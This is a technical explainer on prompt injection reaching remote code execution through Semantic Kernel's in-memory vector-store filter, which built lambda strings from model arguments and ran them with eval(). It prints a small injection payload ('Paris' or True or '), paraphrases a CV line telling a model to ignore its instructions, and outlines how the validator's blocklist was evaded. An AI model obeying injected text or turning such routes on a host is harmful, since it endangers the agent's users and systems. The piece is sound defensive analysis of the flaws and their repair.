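# Remote code execution through vector-store filters and file-writing plugins in AI agent SDKs

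## How a model's function calls reach code on the host

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses which functions to call to carry out a task. The model only produces text, so ordinary software around it performs actions such as looking up a record or saving a file. Developers often take much of that software from an agent SDK (software development kit, also called a framework), a library that connects a model to functions, data stores and other services.

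Semantic Kernel is Microsoft's open-source agent SDK for C#, Python and Java. It has more than 27,000 stars on GitHub. Developers group related functions into plugins, and Semantic Kernel offers these functions to the model as tools to request by name. Microsoft calls the SDK "middleware" because it translates the model's request into a function call and passes the result back.

Semantic Kernel's successor, Microsoft Agent Framework, reached version 1.0 on 3 April 2026, and Microsoft (2026) urged Semantic Kernel users to migrate. Programs built on the older SDK will remain in use for a while. Microsoft has promised to keep fixing critical bugs and security problems in Semantic Kernel 1.x for at least a year after the successor's general release, which means until at least April 2027, counting from version 1.0.

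Two critical flaws in Semantic Kernel became public in February 2026. CVE-2026-26030 let text from the model run as Python code, because the SDK built a search filter out of that text and evaluated it. CVE-2026-25592 let the model write files to the machine running the agent, through a file-transfer function that the SDK accidentally made available to the model. In both cases, words in a conversation become arguments to a running function through the same process as in a harmless request.

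### One request through the loop

To demonstrate the search flaw, Microsoft's security researchers built a small "hotel finder" agent. It keeps hotel records in a vector store, a database that uses lists of numbers called embeddings to find records by meaning. The model can call a function, `search_hotels`, which takes a `city` parameter. A user types "Find hotels in Paris".

Function calling comes next. The model names a function and supplies its arguments, and the SDK runs it. Microsoft's *Function calling with chat completion* breaks this process into six steps, using a pizza-ordering agent as the example. The hotel search follows the same steps.

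1. Semantic Kernel writes a description of every available function in JSON schema, a text format for describing data. The description gives the function's name, its parameters, their types and which of them the model must fill in. It can also include a sentence on what the function is for.
2. The SDK sends these descriptions to the model along with the chat so far.
3. The model replies with either a message for the user or one or more function calls. Here it replies with a call to `search_hotels` in which `city` has the value "Paris". This is still only text, and nothing has run.
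4. Semantic Kernel reads the function name and the arguments out of the reply and converts the arguments to the types that the function expects.
5. The SDK runs the function. In the hotel agent, the function first applies a vector-store filter, an exact condition (city equals Paris) that narrows the records, and then uses the embeddings to compare records by meaning.
6. The SDK adds the result to the chat history and sends it back to the model, which either answers the user or asks for another call. The loop continues until the model returns a message or the number of rounds hits a limit.

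Two details in this list are important for security. The first is that the SDK describes a function to the model only if the developer has marked it, with a `KernelFunction` attribute in C# or a `kernel_function` decorator in Python. This single line above the function determines whether the agent can call it. Other code in the program can call the function either way.

The other is the type conversion in step 4. In the pizza agent, the size has to be small, medium or large and the quantity has to be a whole number, so any other value fails to convert. A city, however, is a plain string, so the conversion accepts any text, whether or not it names a city, and gives no protection. Microsoft advises developers to avoid string parameters where possible, but the reason it gives is that narrower types help the model respond accurately.

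The pizza agent's functions need a cart number and a payment number, which internal services supply instead of the model. The documentation presents this as a way to save the model from processing text it doesn't need. It also improves security, because nothing written in the conversation can change those numbers through the functions' arguments.

### Automatic invocation

No person approves the call to `search_hotels`. According to Microsoft's *Function Invocation Modes*, Semantic Kernel by default runs whatever functions the model chooses, adds the results to the chat history and prompts the model again, without any action by the calling program. One user request can trigger several function calls. If a call fails, the SDK can return the error to the model so that it can correct its arguments and retry. This would presumably also help an attacker whose first attempt was malformed.

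A developer can turn off automatic invocation by setting `autoInvoke` (`auto_invoke` in Python) to false. Semantic Kernel then passes the model's chosen calls to the application, which controls which ones run. The developer can add a check at this point but has to write it themselves. Microsoft's C# sample code for manual mode invokes each call in turn without checking the arguments or asking the user. The sample is meant to show the mechanics, but a developer who copied it unchanged would be about as exposed as one who kept the default.

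### How an attacker reaches the arguments

Prompt injection is text from an attacker that steers a model's behaviour. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) distinguishes two forms by how the text reaches the model. In a direct injection, the attacker puts instructions into input that goes straight to the model, such as a chat message. In an indirect injection, the instructions are in outside content that the agent later reads, such as a web page, an email, a retrieved record or tool output.

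*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The candidate needs no access to the system, because the recruiter's software passes the line to the model.

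The trick works because a model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of the CV as one run of text, and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all of it. Developers can train a model to favour the real instructions, or mark off the outside content with tags, and David C accepts that such measures make attacks harder. But he doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection, because the underlying technology does not distinguish between instructions and data.

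Step 6 of the hotel agent is an obvious place to inject instructions. A hotel owner who writes a listing for the vector store could include a sentence addressed to the model. When a user searches for Paris, the SDK places that sentence in the chat history beside the user's request, and the model may act on it in the next round.

The model composes a function call's arguments from all the text in its context, so an attacker who controls part of that text has some influence over the arguments. *CounterSteer* (2026), which proposes a defence against indirect injection, classifies attacks by what they change. In a "tool hijack", the attacker gets the model to call a tool the attacker chose. In "parameter manipulation", the agent calls the correct tool, but one argument contains the attacker's content.

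Parameter manipulation is the harder of these to stop. *AttriGuard* (2026) explains that if an agent meant to summarise emails tries to send money, a restriction on its tools will block the attempt. But an agent meant to summarise and publish text needs its publishing tool, so the attacker only has to change what it publishes. The hotel agent has the same weakness, because an attacker can exploit its ordinary search function with a strange enough value of `city` and doesn't need a dangerous tool.

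Injected text can influence a model without controlling it, since the model may ignore the text or refuse to act on it. Public records contain few clear cases of real attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) covers the August 2026 risk list from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year running, although it would not have made the top ten by incident counts alone. OWASP attributes this gap to teams working hard to hold these attacks off, so that fewer of them reach a public database. That may well be right, but it is difficult to check because blocked attacks seldom leave a public trace. Either way, OWASP advises teams to assume that injected text will get past the model at some point, and to limit what the model's output can reach.

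### From source to sink

Security researchers' standard terms for the two ends of such a route are the source, where untrusted text enters a program, and the sink, the operation where it does harm, such as running code or writing a file. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026), a study of servers that offer tools to agents through a shared protocol, lists earlier work that found code injection, SQL injection, command injection and path traversal (using a crafted file path to get outside the intended folder) in agents. The model is a new source of untrusted input to these sinks, which were all familiar from older software.

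In the hotel agent, text from the chat box or a stored hotel record reaches the search filter through the `city` argument. The model does the same thing however the filter handles that text. An attacker can get no more than a useless list of hotels if the filter only compares the text with the city in each record, but can run a program if the filter evaluates the text as code.

*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) applies the idea to whole tool calls. It defines a source as a call whose output may bring in an attacker's data, and a sink as a call whose input can cause side effects such as code execution or file changes. This is a sensible way to sort tools whose power is obvious, such as one that runs shell commands. It helps less with a hotel search, which looks like a harmless lookup. The sink there is a line of library code inside the function, which the agent's developer may never have read.

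Tracing the text is also hard because the model can rewrite it. *Ghost in the Agent* comes with a test set of 400 scenarios across 20 open-source agent frameworks. In some, the attacker's words appear verbatim in a later call. In others, the model carries over only their meaning, the words only influence which action comes next, or they reappear in a later session. A check that searched the arguments for copied text would miss much of this.

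These flaws are related to SQL injection, which is nearly 30 years old. In SQL injection, a web application pastes a visitor's input into a database query, and a visitor who types a fragment of the query language changes what the query does. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the input separate from the query, so the database never reads the input as an instruction. Microsoft compares today's agents with the web applications of that period, but David C argues that the comparison is dangerous because it leads developers to expect an equally clean fix for prompt injection.

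David C's warning holds for the model, while Microsoft's comparison holds for everything after it. Getting an attacker's text into the `city` argument is prompt injection, and nobody has an equivalent of the parameterised query to prevent that. Getting the argument to run as code is an ordinary injection flaw, like SQL injection, and a developer can remove it by never building code from the argument.

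### Host and sandbox

The damage a sink can do depends on where it runs. The host is the machine running the agent process. The model often runs on a provider's servers and can affect the host only through the functions that the SDK calls for it. Those functions normally run inside the agent process, with that process's permissions. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) lists local files, stored credentials, and internal services as things an agent can often reach but an outside attacker can't.

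A sandbox is an isolated environment for running generated code. Semantic Kernel's `SessionsPythonPlugin` sends Python code to a sandbox in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The sandbox has its own file system, and code inside it cannot access the host.

That protection covers only what runs in the sandbox. The plugin's helper functions, which move files in and out, run on the host because one end of every transfer is there. The hotel search also runs on the host. Semantic Kernel's developers anticipated abuse of the filter and put a safety check in front of it, but the filter still ran inside the agent process. A developer can therefore truthfully say that an agent runs its generated code in a sandbox even when all of its other functions run on the host.

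Microsoft blames this host-side software for both flaws. "The AI model itself isn't the issue," its researchers write. The model turned language into structured function calls, as designed, but the framework and its tools wrongly trusted the values in those calls. The researchers conclude that developers should treat any parameter the model can influence as input from an attacker. David C is less willing to excuse the model, which he calls "inherently confusable", but he also wants the main safeguards to be fixed rules outside it. He estimates the risk by asking what an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

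The repairs support Microsoft's view of these two flaws. Both changed Semantic Kernel's code, and neither required a different model. A model with better training might have refused the researchers' malicious prompt more often, but the unrepaired filter would still have evaluated any text that got through.

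## The search filter that was built from model output and run as Python

A user who asks for a quiet hotel in Paris wants an exact match on the city and a loose match on "quiet". Embeddings work well for the loose match but badly for the exact one, because the embeddings of quiet hotels in Lyon and Paris can be very close. The vector-store filter therefore removes every hotel outside Paris before the store ranks the rest.

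Microsoft recommends filtering before the similarity search partly because the store then has fewer records to compare, which saves time and processing. A filter can also control access by keeping out records the user has no right to see. If a filter lets too much through, a hotel finder returns some irrelevant hotels, but a store that holds several customers' documents leaks one customer's data to another.

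### Filters written in Python

Python developers used to write a filter by creating a filter object and calling a method on it, such as `equal_to("category", "AI")`, which takes the field's name and the wanted value as separate arguments. In June 2025, version 1.34 of Microsoft's Python SDK replaced these objects with lambdas, which are one-line Python functions without names. The lambda below takes a hotel, `x`, and returns true if the hotel is in Paris.

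```python
lambda x: x.city == 'Paris'
```

Microsoft's announcement, *Semantic Kernel Python Gets a Major Vector Store Upgrade* (2025), promoted lambdas as "type-safe" and expressive. Both qualities help a developer who writes the lambda by hand. A code editor can check the lambda as the developer types, and one ordinary Python condition can combine a category, a minimum score and a tag.

Most databases can't run Python, however, so Microsoft's code for database-backed stores parses the lambda into a syntax tree, which represents the structure of the source code. A translator specific to each database then turns the tree into a query in that database's filter language, and the database receives only this query.

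The in-memory store has no database behind it and keeps its records in a dictionary, Python's built-in table of keys and values, according to Microsoft's *Using the In-Memory connector (Preview)*. Since the records are already Python objects and the lambda is a Python function, the simplest way to filter is to run the lambda on each record and keep those for which it returns true. Microsoft's *Hybrid search using Semantic Kernel Vector Store connectors (Preview)* identifies the in-memory collection as the only one that executes a filter directly.

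This is safe as long as the developer wrote the lambda, since the developer wrote the rest of the agent too. But Semantic Kernel accepts a filter either as a function or as a string containing the text of a lambda. The in-memory store has to convert a string into a function before using it, and it does so with `eval()`, a built-in Python function that evaluates text as code.

### How "Paris" became code

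The developer of the hotel agent doesn't have to write a filter. The `create_search_function` method turns a collection of records into a function the agent can call. By default, this function has three parameters: `query` (the text to search for by meaning), `top` (how many results to return) and `skip` (how many to pass over). None of them produces a filter. To let the model search by city, the developer declares an additional `city` parameter. For each additional parameter, Semantic Kernel's default filter function generates the text of a lambda that compares the field of that name with the value from the model.

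In Microsoft's demonstration, the search for hotels in Paris then went through these steps.

1. The model called `search_hotels` with "Paris" as the city.
2. The default filter function pasted `Paris` between the quotation marks of a template, which produced the text `lambda x: x.city == 'Paris'`.
3. A validator inspected the text for dangerous code.
4. `eval()` turned the text into a working function.
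5. The store ran this function on each hotel and kept those for which it returned true.
6. The store ranked the remaining hotels by similarity.

Programmers call the second step string interpolation, inserting a value into a marked place in text. It is harmless in a form letter that inserts a name after "Dear". In the vulnerable filter function, the text was Python code, and the function inserted the model's value unchanged. `eval()` received a single string, with no record of which characters came from Semantic Kernel's template and which from the conversation.

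Only quotation marks separated the model's output from the code around it. Python treats everything between an opening quotation mark and the next matching one as text, and what follows as code. Even an ordinary place name can break this separation if it contains an apostrophe. For a search in L'Aquila, a city in central Italy, the template produces the following filter.

```python
lambda x: x.city == 'L'Aquila'
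```

Python reads `'L'` as the whole city, can't parse the letters after it, and reports a syntax error. Errors like this often reveal an injection flaw, and surnames such as O'Brien have exposed many of these flaws in web forms. In an agent the symptom is easier to miss, because the SDK can return the error to the model, which may retry with a different spelling without reporting the error.

### A value that changes the filter

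The apostrophe in L'Aquila breaks the filter by accident. Someone who knows the template can use an apostrophe deliberately, to make a filter that still runs but has a different meaning. Suppose that the model passes this harmless value as the city:

```text
Paris' or True or '
```

The template turns it into this filter:

```python
lambda x: x.city == 'Paris' or True or ''
```

The three conditions, joined by `or`, are now the original comparison, the constant `True` and an empty string. The empty string doesn't affect the result. It only uses up the template's closing quotation mark, which would otherwise cause a syntax error. Python checks the conditions from left to right and stops at the first one that holds. A hotel in Lyon fails the comparison with Paris but passes on `True`, so the filter matches every hotel in the store.

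The user gets too many hotels, which does no great harm. But text from the conversation has rewritten the filter's condition, which no city name should be able to do. Semantic Kernel had fixed that condition (the city must equal some value) and left the model to fill in only the value.

In a store that holds several customers' documents, the damage would depend on how the developer kept the customers apart. In Semantic Kernel's source code, multiple filters are combined with AND, so a record has to pass all of them. If the developer sets a fixed filter for the customer and lets the model fill in only a topic, "or True" in the topic defeats the topic filter, but the customer filter still applies. If the model also fills in the customer's name, the customer filter offers little protection even without "or True", because an attacker could ask for another customer's documents.

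### From a condition to a command

`True` is a simple Python expression, but `eval()` would also accept a much longer one. An expression is any code that produces a value, and it can include function calls. A function can do other things before it returns a value, such as read a file or start a program. Python has to run the function to get that value, so the store would trigger these side effects while checking whether a hotel matched.

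Injected code in the position of `True` would run when the store applied the function to a hotel, not when `eval()` created the function. It would run once for each hotel outside Paris, because Python moves past the first comparison only for those hotels. This would happen whether or not the search then returned sensible results.

This is worse than a typical SQL injection, which limits the attacker to the database's query language and usually to what the application's database account allows. With the in-memory store, the attacker can write Python, a general-purpose language, and run it inside the agent process with all of that process's permissions.

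Microsoft's researchers demonstrated the attack by opening Calculator, a common harmless way to show that an attacker can start programs. A single prompt made the agent call `search_hotels` with a malicious city value that got past the validator, and Calculator opened on the machine running the agent. The researchers needed no browser exploit, malicious attachment or memory corruption. In a deployed agent, the program would start on the server that hosts it.

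### Two routes to the filter

Microsoft gives two conditions for an attack. The attacker must be able to inject a prompt and so influence the agent's inputs, and the agent must have a search plugin that uses the in-memory store in its default configuration.

Either a direct or an indirect injection meets the first condition. The second condition is narrower than it may seem, because the flaw affects only the Python SDK, and the default filter function writes no filter from the model's arguments unless the developer has declared a parameter such as `city`. With only the three default parameters, the model's query text goes to the similarity search, the other two arguments are whole numbers, and none of the three reaches the text of a lambda. Still, declaring a parameter is the obvious choice for a developer who wants a filtered search. "Default configuration" here means only that the developer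 did not replace the default filter function, which few would have seen a reason to do.

GitHub's public advisory, *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026), describes the flaw more broadly, as code injection in the store's filter feature, and does not mention prompts or models. Miggo, a security company that analysed the patch, traced the flaw to the function that parses filter strings and described an attacker who supplies a crafted filter string.

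Both descriptions also fit a simpler attack that doesn't involve a model. The store's `search` method accepts a filter as a string, so a hotel website could pass whatever a user types into an "advanced search" box directly to the store. The website would then be open to attack without prompt injection.

This direct route is easier for an attacker because the attacker writes the entire lambda and the application delivers it unchanged every time. An attacker who goes through the model controls only the text between two quotation marks and must get the model to copy it exactly. The model might instead refuse, correct the punctuation, or search for an ordinary value such as "Paris".

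The route through the model is harder for the developer to notice, though. A security reviewer would immediately recognise the mistake in an advanced-search box that accepts Python code, but the hotel agent's developer only declared that hotels have a city.

### Keeping the city as data

A safe filter function never puts the city into the text of a program. A developer using the in-memory store could write this one:

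```python
def filter_by_city(filter=None, parameters=None, **kwargs):
    city = kwargs["city"]
    return lambda hotel: hotel.city == city
```

The developer passes `filter_by_city` to `create_search_function` as `filter_update_function`, and Semantic Kernel uses it in place of the default. The lambda is now written in the developer's file and refers to the city through a variable. Python parses the lambda when it loads the program, before any conversation begins, so nothing in a conversation can change its structure. If the model passes `Paris' or True or '`, the store looks for hotels in a city with that name and finds none. Searches for cities with an apostrophe in their name, such as L'Aquila, work normally.

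This has the same effect as a parameterised query in SQL, because the condition and the value stay separate until the comparison. Semantic Kernel's older filter objects used a similar design, taking the field and value as separate arguments.

The short version above assumes the model must always supply a city. It also discards any filter the developer set earlier, such as one that restricts results to a single customer. To keep an earlier filter, the developer can return both filters in a list.

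Although the safe version is short, Microsoft may have written lambdas as strings to support the database-backed stores. Their translators work from a lambda's source text, and in the source text of `filter_by_city` the city appears only as a variable name, so they have no value to put into the query. The default filter function has to serve every kind of store, and writing the value into the lambda's text lets all of them use it. If that was the reason, the one store that runs the text became vulnerable because of a requirement of the database-backed stores.

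The version history fits this explanation. Microsoft (2025) added the default filter function on 19 June 2025, in the same overhaul that let developers create search functions directly on any kind of collection. In the announcement five days later, Microsoft praised lambdas because an editor can check them, but an editor can't check one that the SDK assembles as a string while the agent is running.

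By April 2026 Microsoft had kept the string and changed how the value enters it. The default filter function now passes each value through `repr()`, a built-in function that writes a value as it would appear in Python source code, with its quotation marks included. The harmless example then produces this filter:

```python
lambda x: x.city == "Paris' or True or '"
```

`repr()` uses double quotation marks here because the value contains single ones. When a value contains both kinds, `repr()` puts a backslash before any mark that would end the text early. Either way, Python reads the whole value as one piece of text, and the filter compares it with each hotel's city. The field name still goes into the lambda as is, but the developer chooses it and the model can't change it.

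This repair is closer to SQL escaping (marking special characters so that they are read as ordinary text) than to a parameterised query. It should hold for the text, numbers and lists that a model can send as arguments, since `repr()` writes them all as plain values. It is a little more fragile than passing the value as a variable, because the value still goes through `eval()` and the filter is safe only if the quoting is correct every time.

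The change to `repr()` also stops a city from turning into a condition by quoting it correctly, which the validator can't do. The harmless value contains no dangerous code for a validator to find, and even the rebuilt validator permits `or` and constants such as `True`, because legitimate filters use them. Quoting doesn't protect an application that accepts whole filters from its users, so that application still depends on the validator.

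### The documentation warning

Microsoft's documentation says filters "should not be set by untrusted sources, including by LLM [large language model] inputs", according to Intelligibberish's *Two Critical Flaws in Microsoft's AI SDK Could Let Attackers Hijack Enterprise*. The article doesn't date the warning, so it is unclear whether the warning was there before the flaw became public in February 2026. It also doesn't name the page. The most likely source is Microsoft's guide to hybrid search, since it explains how each store handles a filter, but that is a guess.

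A developer who chose the in-memory store was more likely to have read the page about that store. In November 2025, that page had no warning about untrusted filters, only a notice that the features were in preview and might change. Microsoft recommended the store there for prototyping and for cases that need high-speed in-memory operations. A developer could reasonably have taken the second recommendation as permission to use the store in production. Three months later, GitHub's advisory listed avoiding the store in production as a workaround.

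Even a prominent warning would have been hard to reconcile with the SDK's default behaviour. Microsoft's *How to use Vector Stores with Semantic Kernel Text Search* shows developers how to turn a store into a plugin for function calling, and suggests one plugin for hotels and another for restaurants. The purpose of such a plugin is to let the model fill in search arguments. By default, the Python SDK turned any additional argument into a filter, so a developer who added a `city` parameter was letting the model help set a filter, probably without realising it. A comment in the source code of `create_search_function` says that the default adds "equal to" filters for additional parameters, but doesn't indicate that these filters are code or that one of the stores will evaluate them.

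Letting a model write a whole lambda is an obvious risk, while letting it choose a city for the filter is using function calling as intended. In Microsoft's defence, it may well have had this distinction in mind when it wrote the warning. But the distinction failed in the vulnerable version, where a city name containing an apostrophe could become part of the filter's code. Intelligibberish calls the warning "clearly insufficient", which seems right, because a careful developer could have read it, let the model choose only the city, and believed they had followed it.

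## Why the filter's safety check failed and how it was rebuilt

Semantic Kernel's developers put the validator in front of `eval()` to stop dangerous filters. Microsoft's researchers got a malicious city value past it because it accepted any code that wasn't specifically prohibited. The rebuilt validator mostly uses an allowlist, which rejects any code the developers haven't approved.

### What the validator checked

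The validator parsed each filter into a syntax tree, which separates code from quoted text. A plain text search makes a poor safety check because it can't make this distinction. If it rejected every filter containing `open`, the name of a Python function that reads and writes files, it would also block searches for hotels in Copenhagen. The filter `lambda x: x.city == 'Paris'` has the following tree, with a few bookkeeping nodes left out.

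```text
Lambda, with parameter x
└── Compare, using ==
    ├── Attribute "city"
    │   └── Name "x"
    └── Constant 'Paris'
```

Each line is a node. The Compare node has one branch for each side of the `==`. On the left, the Name node refers to the hotel, and the Attribute node fetches its city. The right side is a Constant, a fixed value. The letters "open" would be part of a Constant in a search for Copenhagen, but they would be a Name in a filter that used the `open` function.

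According to Microsoft, the original safety check had three parts:

1. The filter had to be a lambda. The validator rejected anything else, such as an import statement or a class definition.
2. The validator compared every Name and Attribute node with a list of forbidden names, which included `eval`, `exec`, `open` and `__import__`. A single match was enough to reject the filter.
3. Semantic Kernel gave `eval()` an empty table in place of Python's usual built-in functions. A call to `open` would then fail even if the validator had missed it.

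The Paris filter passes easily. It is a lambda, its only names are `x` and `city`, and it uses no built-in functions.

Microsoft's researchers call this approach "solid in theory" and blame its failure on the fragility of blocklists in a language as flexible as Python, where code can reach a forbidden operation through different syntax or a library. That assessment is generous to the design, because all three parts rely on the same assumption, that an attacker will use a dangerous function by writing its name. An attacker who found another way to the function could get past all three at once.

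### Four gaps

Requiring the filter to be a lambda added very little protection. `eval()` accepts only expressions, so it would have rejected import statements and class definitions anyway. A lambda's body can be almost any expression, including a long series of function calls, and the validator checked only that the outermost node was a lambda. In the hotel agent, the template itself supplied `lambda x:`, so anything an attacker entered as the city was already inside a lambda and passed this part of the check as long as the result was valid Python.

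Microsoft's researchers used several names that weren't on the list of forbidden names, including a method that loads modules and a function that runs shell commands. The developers could have added these, and presumably others as they were reported, but Python's standard library is large and every package installed alongside the agent adds more names. Some of the names in the attack also look harmless, such as an attribute that holds the name of a class, which programmers often use in error messages. It became dangerous only in combination with other steps, which the filter couldn't detect by checking one name at a time.

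Removing the built-in functions only stopped a filter from reaching them by name. When Python code mentions a bare name such as `open`, Python looks it up among the program's variables and then among the built-ins, so emptying the table of built-ins makes that lookup fail. But a filter can get objects without looking up any built-in name. It can write a number or a piece of text directly, and it always receives a hotel record to work on. Every Python object is linked to its class, and classes are linked to one another, so code that follows these links can reach powerful parts of the language. The researchers did this, starting from an ordinary object. The developers couldn't have closed this route by removing the objects, because a filter needs objects to compare.

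The validator also never inspected Subscript nodes, which Python creates for square brackets. In Microsoft's example, the attacker writes a forbidden attribute name as text inside brackets instead of after a dot. The example is slightly imprecise, because brackets normally look up an entry in a container such as a list or dictionary, and most objects don't offer their attributes that way. But Python keeps many functions in dictionaries under their names, and code that reached one of these dictionaries could use brackets to fetch a function. The name would then be a Constant, like 'Paris', which the validator didn't compare with its list. Checking constants too wouldn't have helped much, since an expression can join two harmless pieces of text into a forbidden name.

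Microsoft's demonstration didn't need this fourth gap, but the gap shows the weakness of a blocklist for code. The developers had to anticipate every dangerous name and every kind of syntax in which a name could appear, because an attacker needed only one omission.

### The four layers of the repair

If something harmless is left off an allowlist, a legitimate filter fails and a user complains, whereas leaving something dangerous off a blocklist causes no visible problem until someone exploits it.

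The server-automation tool Ansible already used this method in its *safe eval* function, which lists the types of syntax-tree node it permits before it evaluates any text. In the function's comments, Ansible's developers credit a Stack Overflow discussion of the technique. They also tell programmers to clean data from untrusted remote sources before passing it to the function, so the developers evidently didn't rely on the allowlist alone.

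Microsoft described a repair with four layers in May 2026. Two filters show how they work together.

```python
lambda x: x.city == 'Paris'
lambda x: x.city == 'Paris' or print(x.__class__)
```

The second filter is harmless but suspicious. If it ran with the usual built-ins, it would print the class of each hotel record outside Paris. But no hotel search needs to call `print` or check a record's class, and a real attack would involve similar steps.

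1. The validator permits only certain types of node, such as comparisons, boolean logic, arithmetic and literal values. It must also permit Name and Attribute nodes, because even the Paris filter contains them, and it lets call nodes through to the next layer. Both filters pass.
2. The validator checks each function call against a list of safe functions. The Paris filter makes no calls. The suspicious filter calls `print`, and fails unless someone has put `print` on the list.
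3. The validator rejects attributes that lead from an object to its class and on to other classes. `city` is acceptable, but `__class__` is on the blocklist, so the suspicious filter fails here too.
4. The only bare name a filter may use is the lambda's own parameter, here `x`. The Paris filter passes. `print` is another bare name, so the suspicious filter breaks this rule as well.

A single violation causes a rejection. Because the layers overlap, a mistake in one list is no longer enough to let an attack through. The researchers' attack had to follow links between classes and call functions, so the second and third layers should each be able to stop it. In the old design, the incomplete list of names was the only real obstacle.

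Read literally, the fourth layer is stricter than the second. The built-in function `len`, which counts the items in a list, is also a bare name, so a filter could not call it even if it were on the list of safe functions. Filters could then call only methods, which follow a dot, such as `startswith` in `x.city.startswith('P')`.

The third layer is still a blocklist, so it has the old weakness on a smaller scale. An allowlist of node types can't replace it, because `x.city` and `x.__class__` both produce an Attribute node. Microsoft's library developers also can't write a universal list of safe attributes, because each application names its own fields. But an application developer declares a record's fields when creating a collection, so the store could build its own list from them. The validator could then accept only those fields and a few approved methods. This would be safer than trying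 to list every dangerous attribute in Python.

Microsoft writes that the four layers "eliminate every escape primitive", meaning every building block an attacker would need to turn a filter into a program. A blocklist alone can't really guarantee that, because it may omit a dangerous attribute. The claim is more believable for the four layers together, since an attacker who found such an attribute would still have very little to call.

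The repair doesn't prevent every kind of abuse. The validator permits arithmetic, and if that includes powers, a short filter could compute a number so large that the agent stalls. This wouldn't give an attacker control of the machine, but it could make the agent unavailable to other users. Semantic Kernel now quotes the model's value with `repr()`, which keeps such filters out of the `city` argument. An application that accepts whole filters from its users would still need a time limit or a stricter allowlist.

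### Which release contained which layer

The February 2026 advisory describes a much smaller repair than Microsoft described in May. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026) reproduces the advisory, which lists version 1.39.4 as the fix and links to pull request 13505, a proposed change to the project's code. The advisory describes this change only as blocking dangerous attribute names.

The code matches the advisory. For the third layer, Miggo found that the pull request added a set named `blocked_filter_attributes` and made the validator raise an error when an Attribute node used any name in the set. Miggo attributes the original flaw to a lack of input sanitisation, which is hard to reconcile with the validator Microsoft describes, but its account of the patch is specific.

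The other three layers must have come from a different change. NewReleases' *vectordata dotnet 10.0.0*, a changelog on a site that tracks software releases, lists two earlier changes to the in-memory filter. Semantic Kernel's developers made another in March 2026. The table gives the developers' titles for these changes.

| Python version | Pull request | Title of the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.39.1 | 13440 | "improve the filtering of in-memory vector stores" |
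| 1.39.2 | 13457 | "inversed the filter logic for InMemory vector stores" |
| 1.39.3 | none | no change to the filter |
| 1.39.4 | 13505 | "refinement of filtering" |
| 1.41.0 | 13637 | "Refinement of in memory vector collection filter" |

A developer might well write "Inversed the filter logic" to describe replacing a blocklist with an allowlist. So the allowlists for nodes and calls most likely arrived in 1.39.2, probably with the restriction on names, and the attribute blocklist followed in 1.39.4. This fits Microsoft's advice in May, which presents 1.39.4 as sufficient straight after describing all four layers. However, only the attribute layer has a certain date, and some of the other layers could have come in 1.39.1 or even 1.41.0. The switch to `repr()`, which is not among Microsoft's four layers, may also have come in the March change.

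If this history is right, versions 1.39.2 and 1.39.3 already had allowlists, yet GitLab lists every version before 1.39.4 as affected. This may be because the allowlists had to permit Attribute nodes. A filter made entirely of permitted node types could still have followed links from an object to its class. Pull request 13505 blocked those links.

Developers would have had trouble spotting any of this from the release notes. The NewReleases copy of the 1.39.2 notes lists only the inverted filter logic and the new version number, with no mention of security. Projects often don't disclose a security fix until they publish an advisory, so that attackers get less warning. But Semantic Kernel is open source, so attackers could have learned more from the changed code than users could from the notes.

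### Doing without an evaluator

Filters that pass the rebuilt validator still go to `eval()`, which can run any Python expression, so the store is safe only if the validator rejects every harmful one. The alternative is to remove the evaluator, represent each filter as data with a field, an operator and a value, and apply it using a fixed set of comparisons.

```python
import operator

OPERATORS = {
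    "equals": operator.eq,
    "less_than": operator.lt,
    "greater_than": operator.gt,
}

def matches(hotel, field, op, wanted):
    return OPERATORS[op](hotel[field], wanted)
```

In this sketch, each hotel is a dictionary of fields. The call `matches(hotel, "city", "equals", "Paris")` returns true for a hotel in Paris. If the model supplies an operator that isn't in the table, Python raises an error. An unexpected city value matches no hotel, because the function never treats a value as code.

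The square brackets in `hotel[field]` can access only the hotel's own fields, so a request for a field called `__class__` fails. Python's `getattr` function would instead let the caller read any attribute of the record, including the internal ones that Microsoft had to block.

Other products already filter in this way. Chroma, a vector database, lets developers compare a field with a value using =, ≠, <, ≤, > and ≥, and test whether a value is in a list or a document contains some text. *InMemoryPropertyFilter*, from the agent framework Embabel, is a closer comparison because it does the same job as Semantic Kernel's in-memory filter. It matches structured filter expressions against keys and values in memory, and Embabel recommends it as a fallback for stores that have no query support of their own.

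Semantic Kernel's older filter objects also had a fixed set of operators, but too few of them. A contributor's request, *Python: Support BetweenFilterClause or RangeFilterClause for Redis* (moonbox3, 2025), pointed out that the SDK offered only two filters, one for an equal value and one for a matching tag. A developer could ask for hotels in Paris but not for hotels between €100 and €200 a night. Each missing comparison required a new class in the library. Lambdas removed that need four months later by letting developers write `100 <= x.price <= 200`.

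A larger set of operators would also have solved the price problem, but some conditions are hard to express as a field, an operator and a value. A user with €500 for three nights needs a filter that multiplies the price by three. A search for hotels with free rooms might compare two fields of the same record, the number of rooms and the number of bookings. Chroma's style of filter can't express either condition directly, so the application would have to calculate a new value in advance or filter the results afterwards. The restricted evaluator handles both because it permits arithmetic and comparisons between any two attributes of `x`.

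The restricted evaluator also prevents a filter from calling a function the developer wrote, such as one that works out a hotel's distance from a station. Nor can a filter refer to a variable such as `max_price`, because the only bare name it may use is `x`. A developer who builds a filter string therefore has to write the price into the text. This is safe with careful quoting, but it is the same step where the original mistake let a city name become code.

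The hotel agent gained nothing from the extra power of an evaluator, because the default filter function only compared a field with a value using `==`, the simplest operator in any fixed set. Developers who need a more complicated condition can still write the lambda in their own source code. The evaluator is useful mainly to applications that assemble filter text at runtime, which are also the most exposed to injection.

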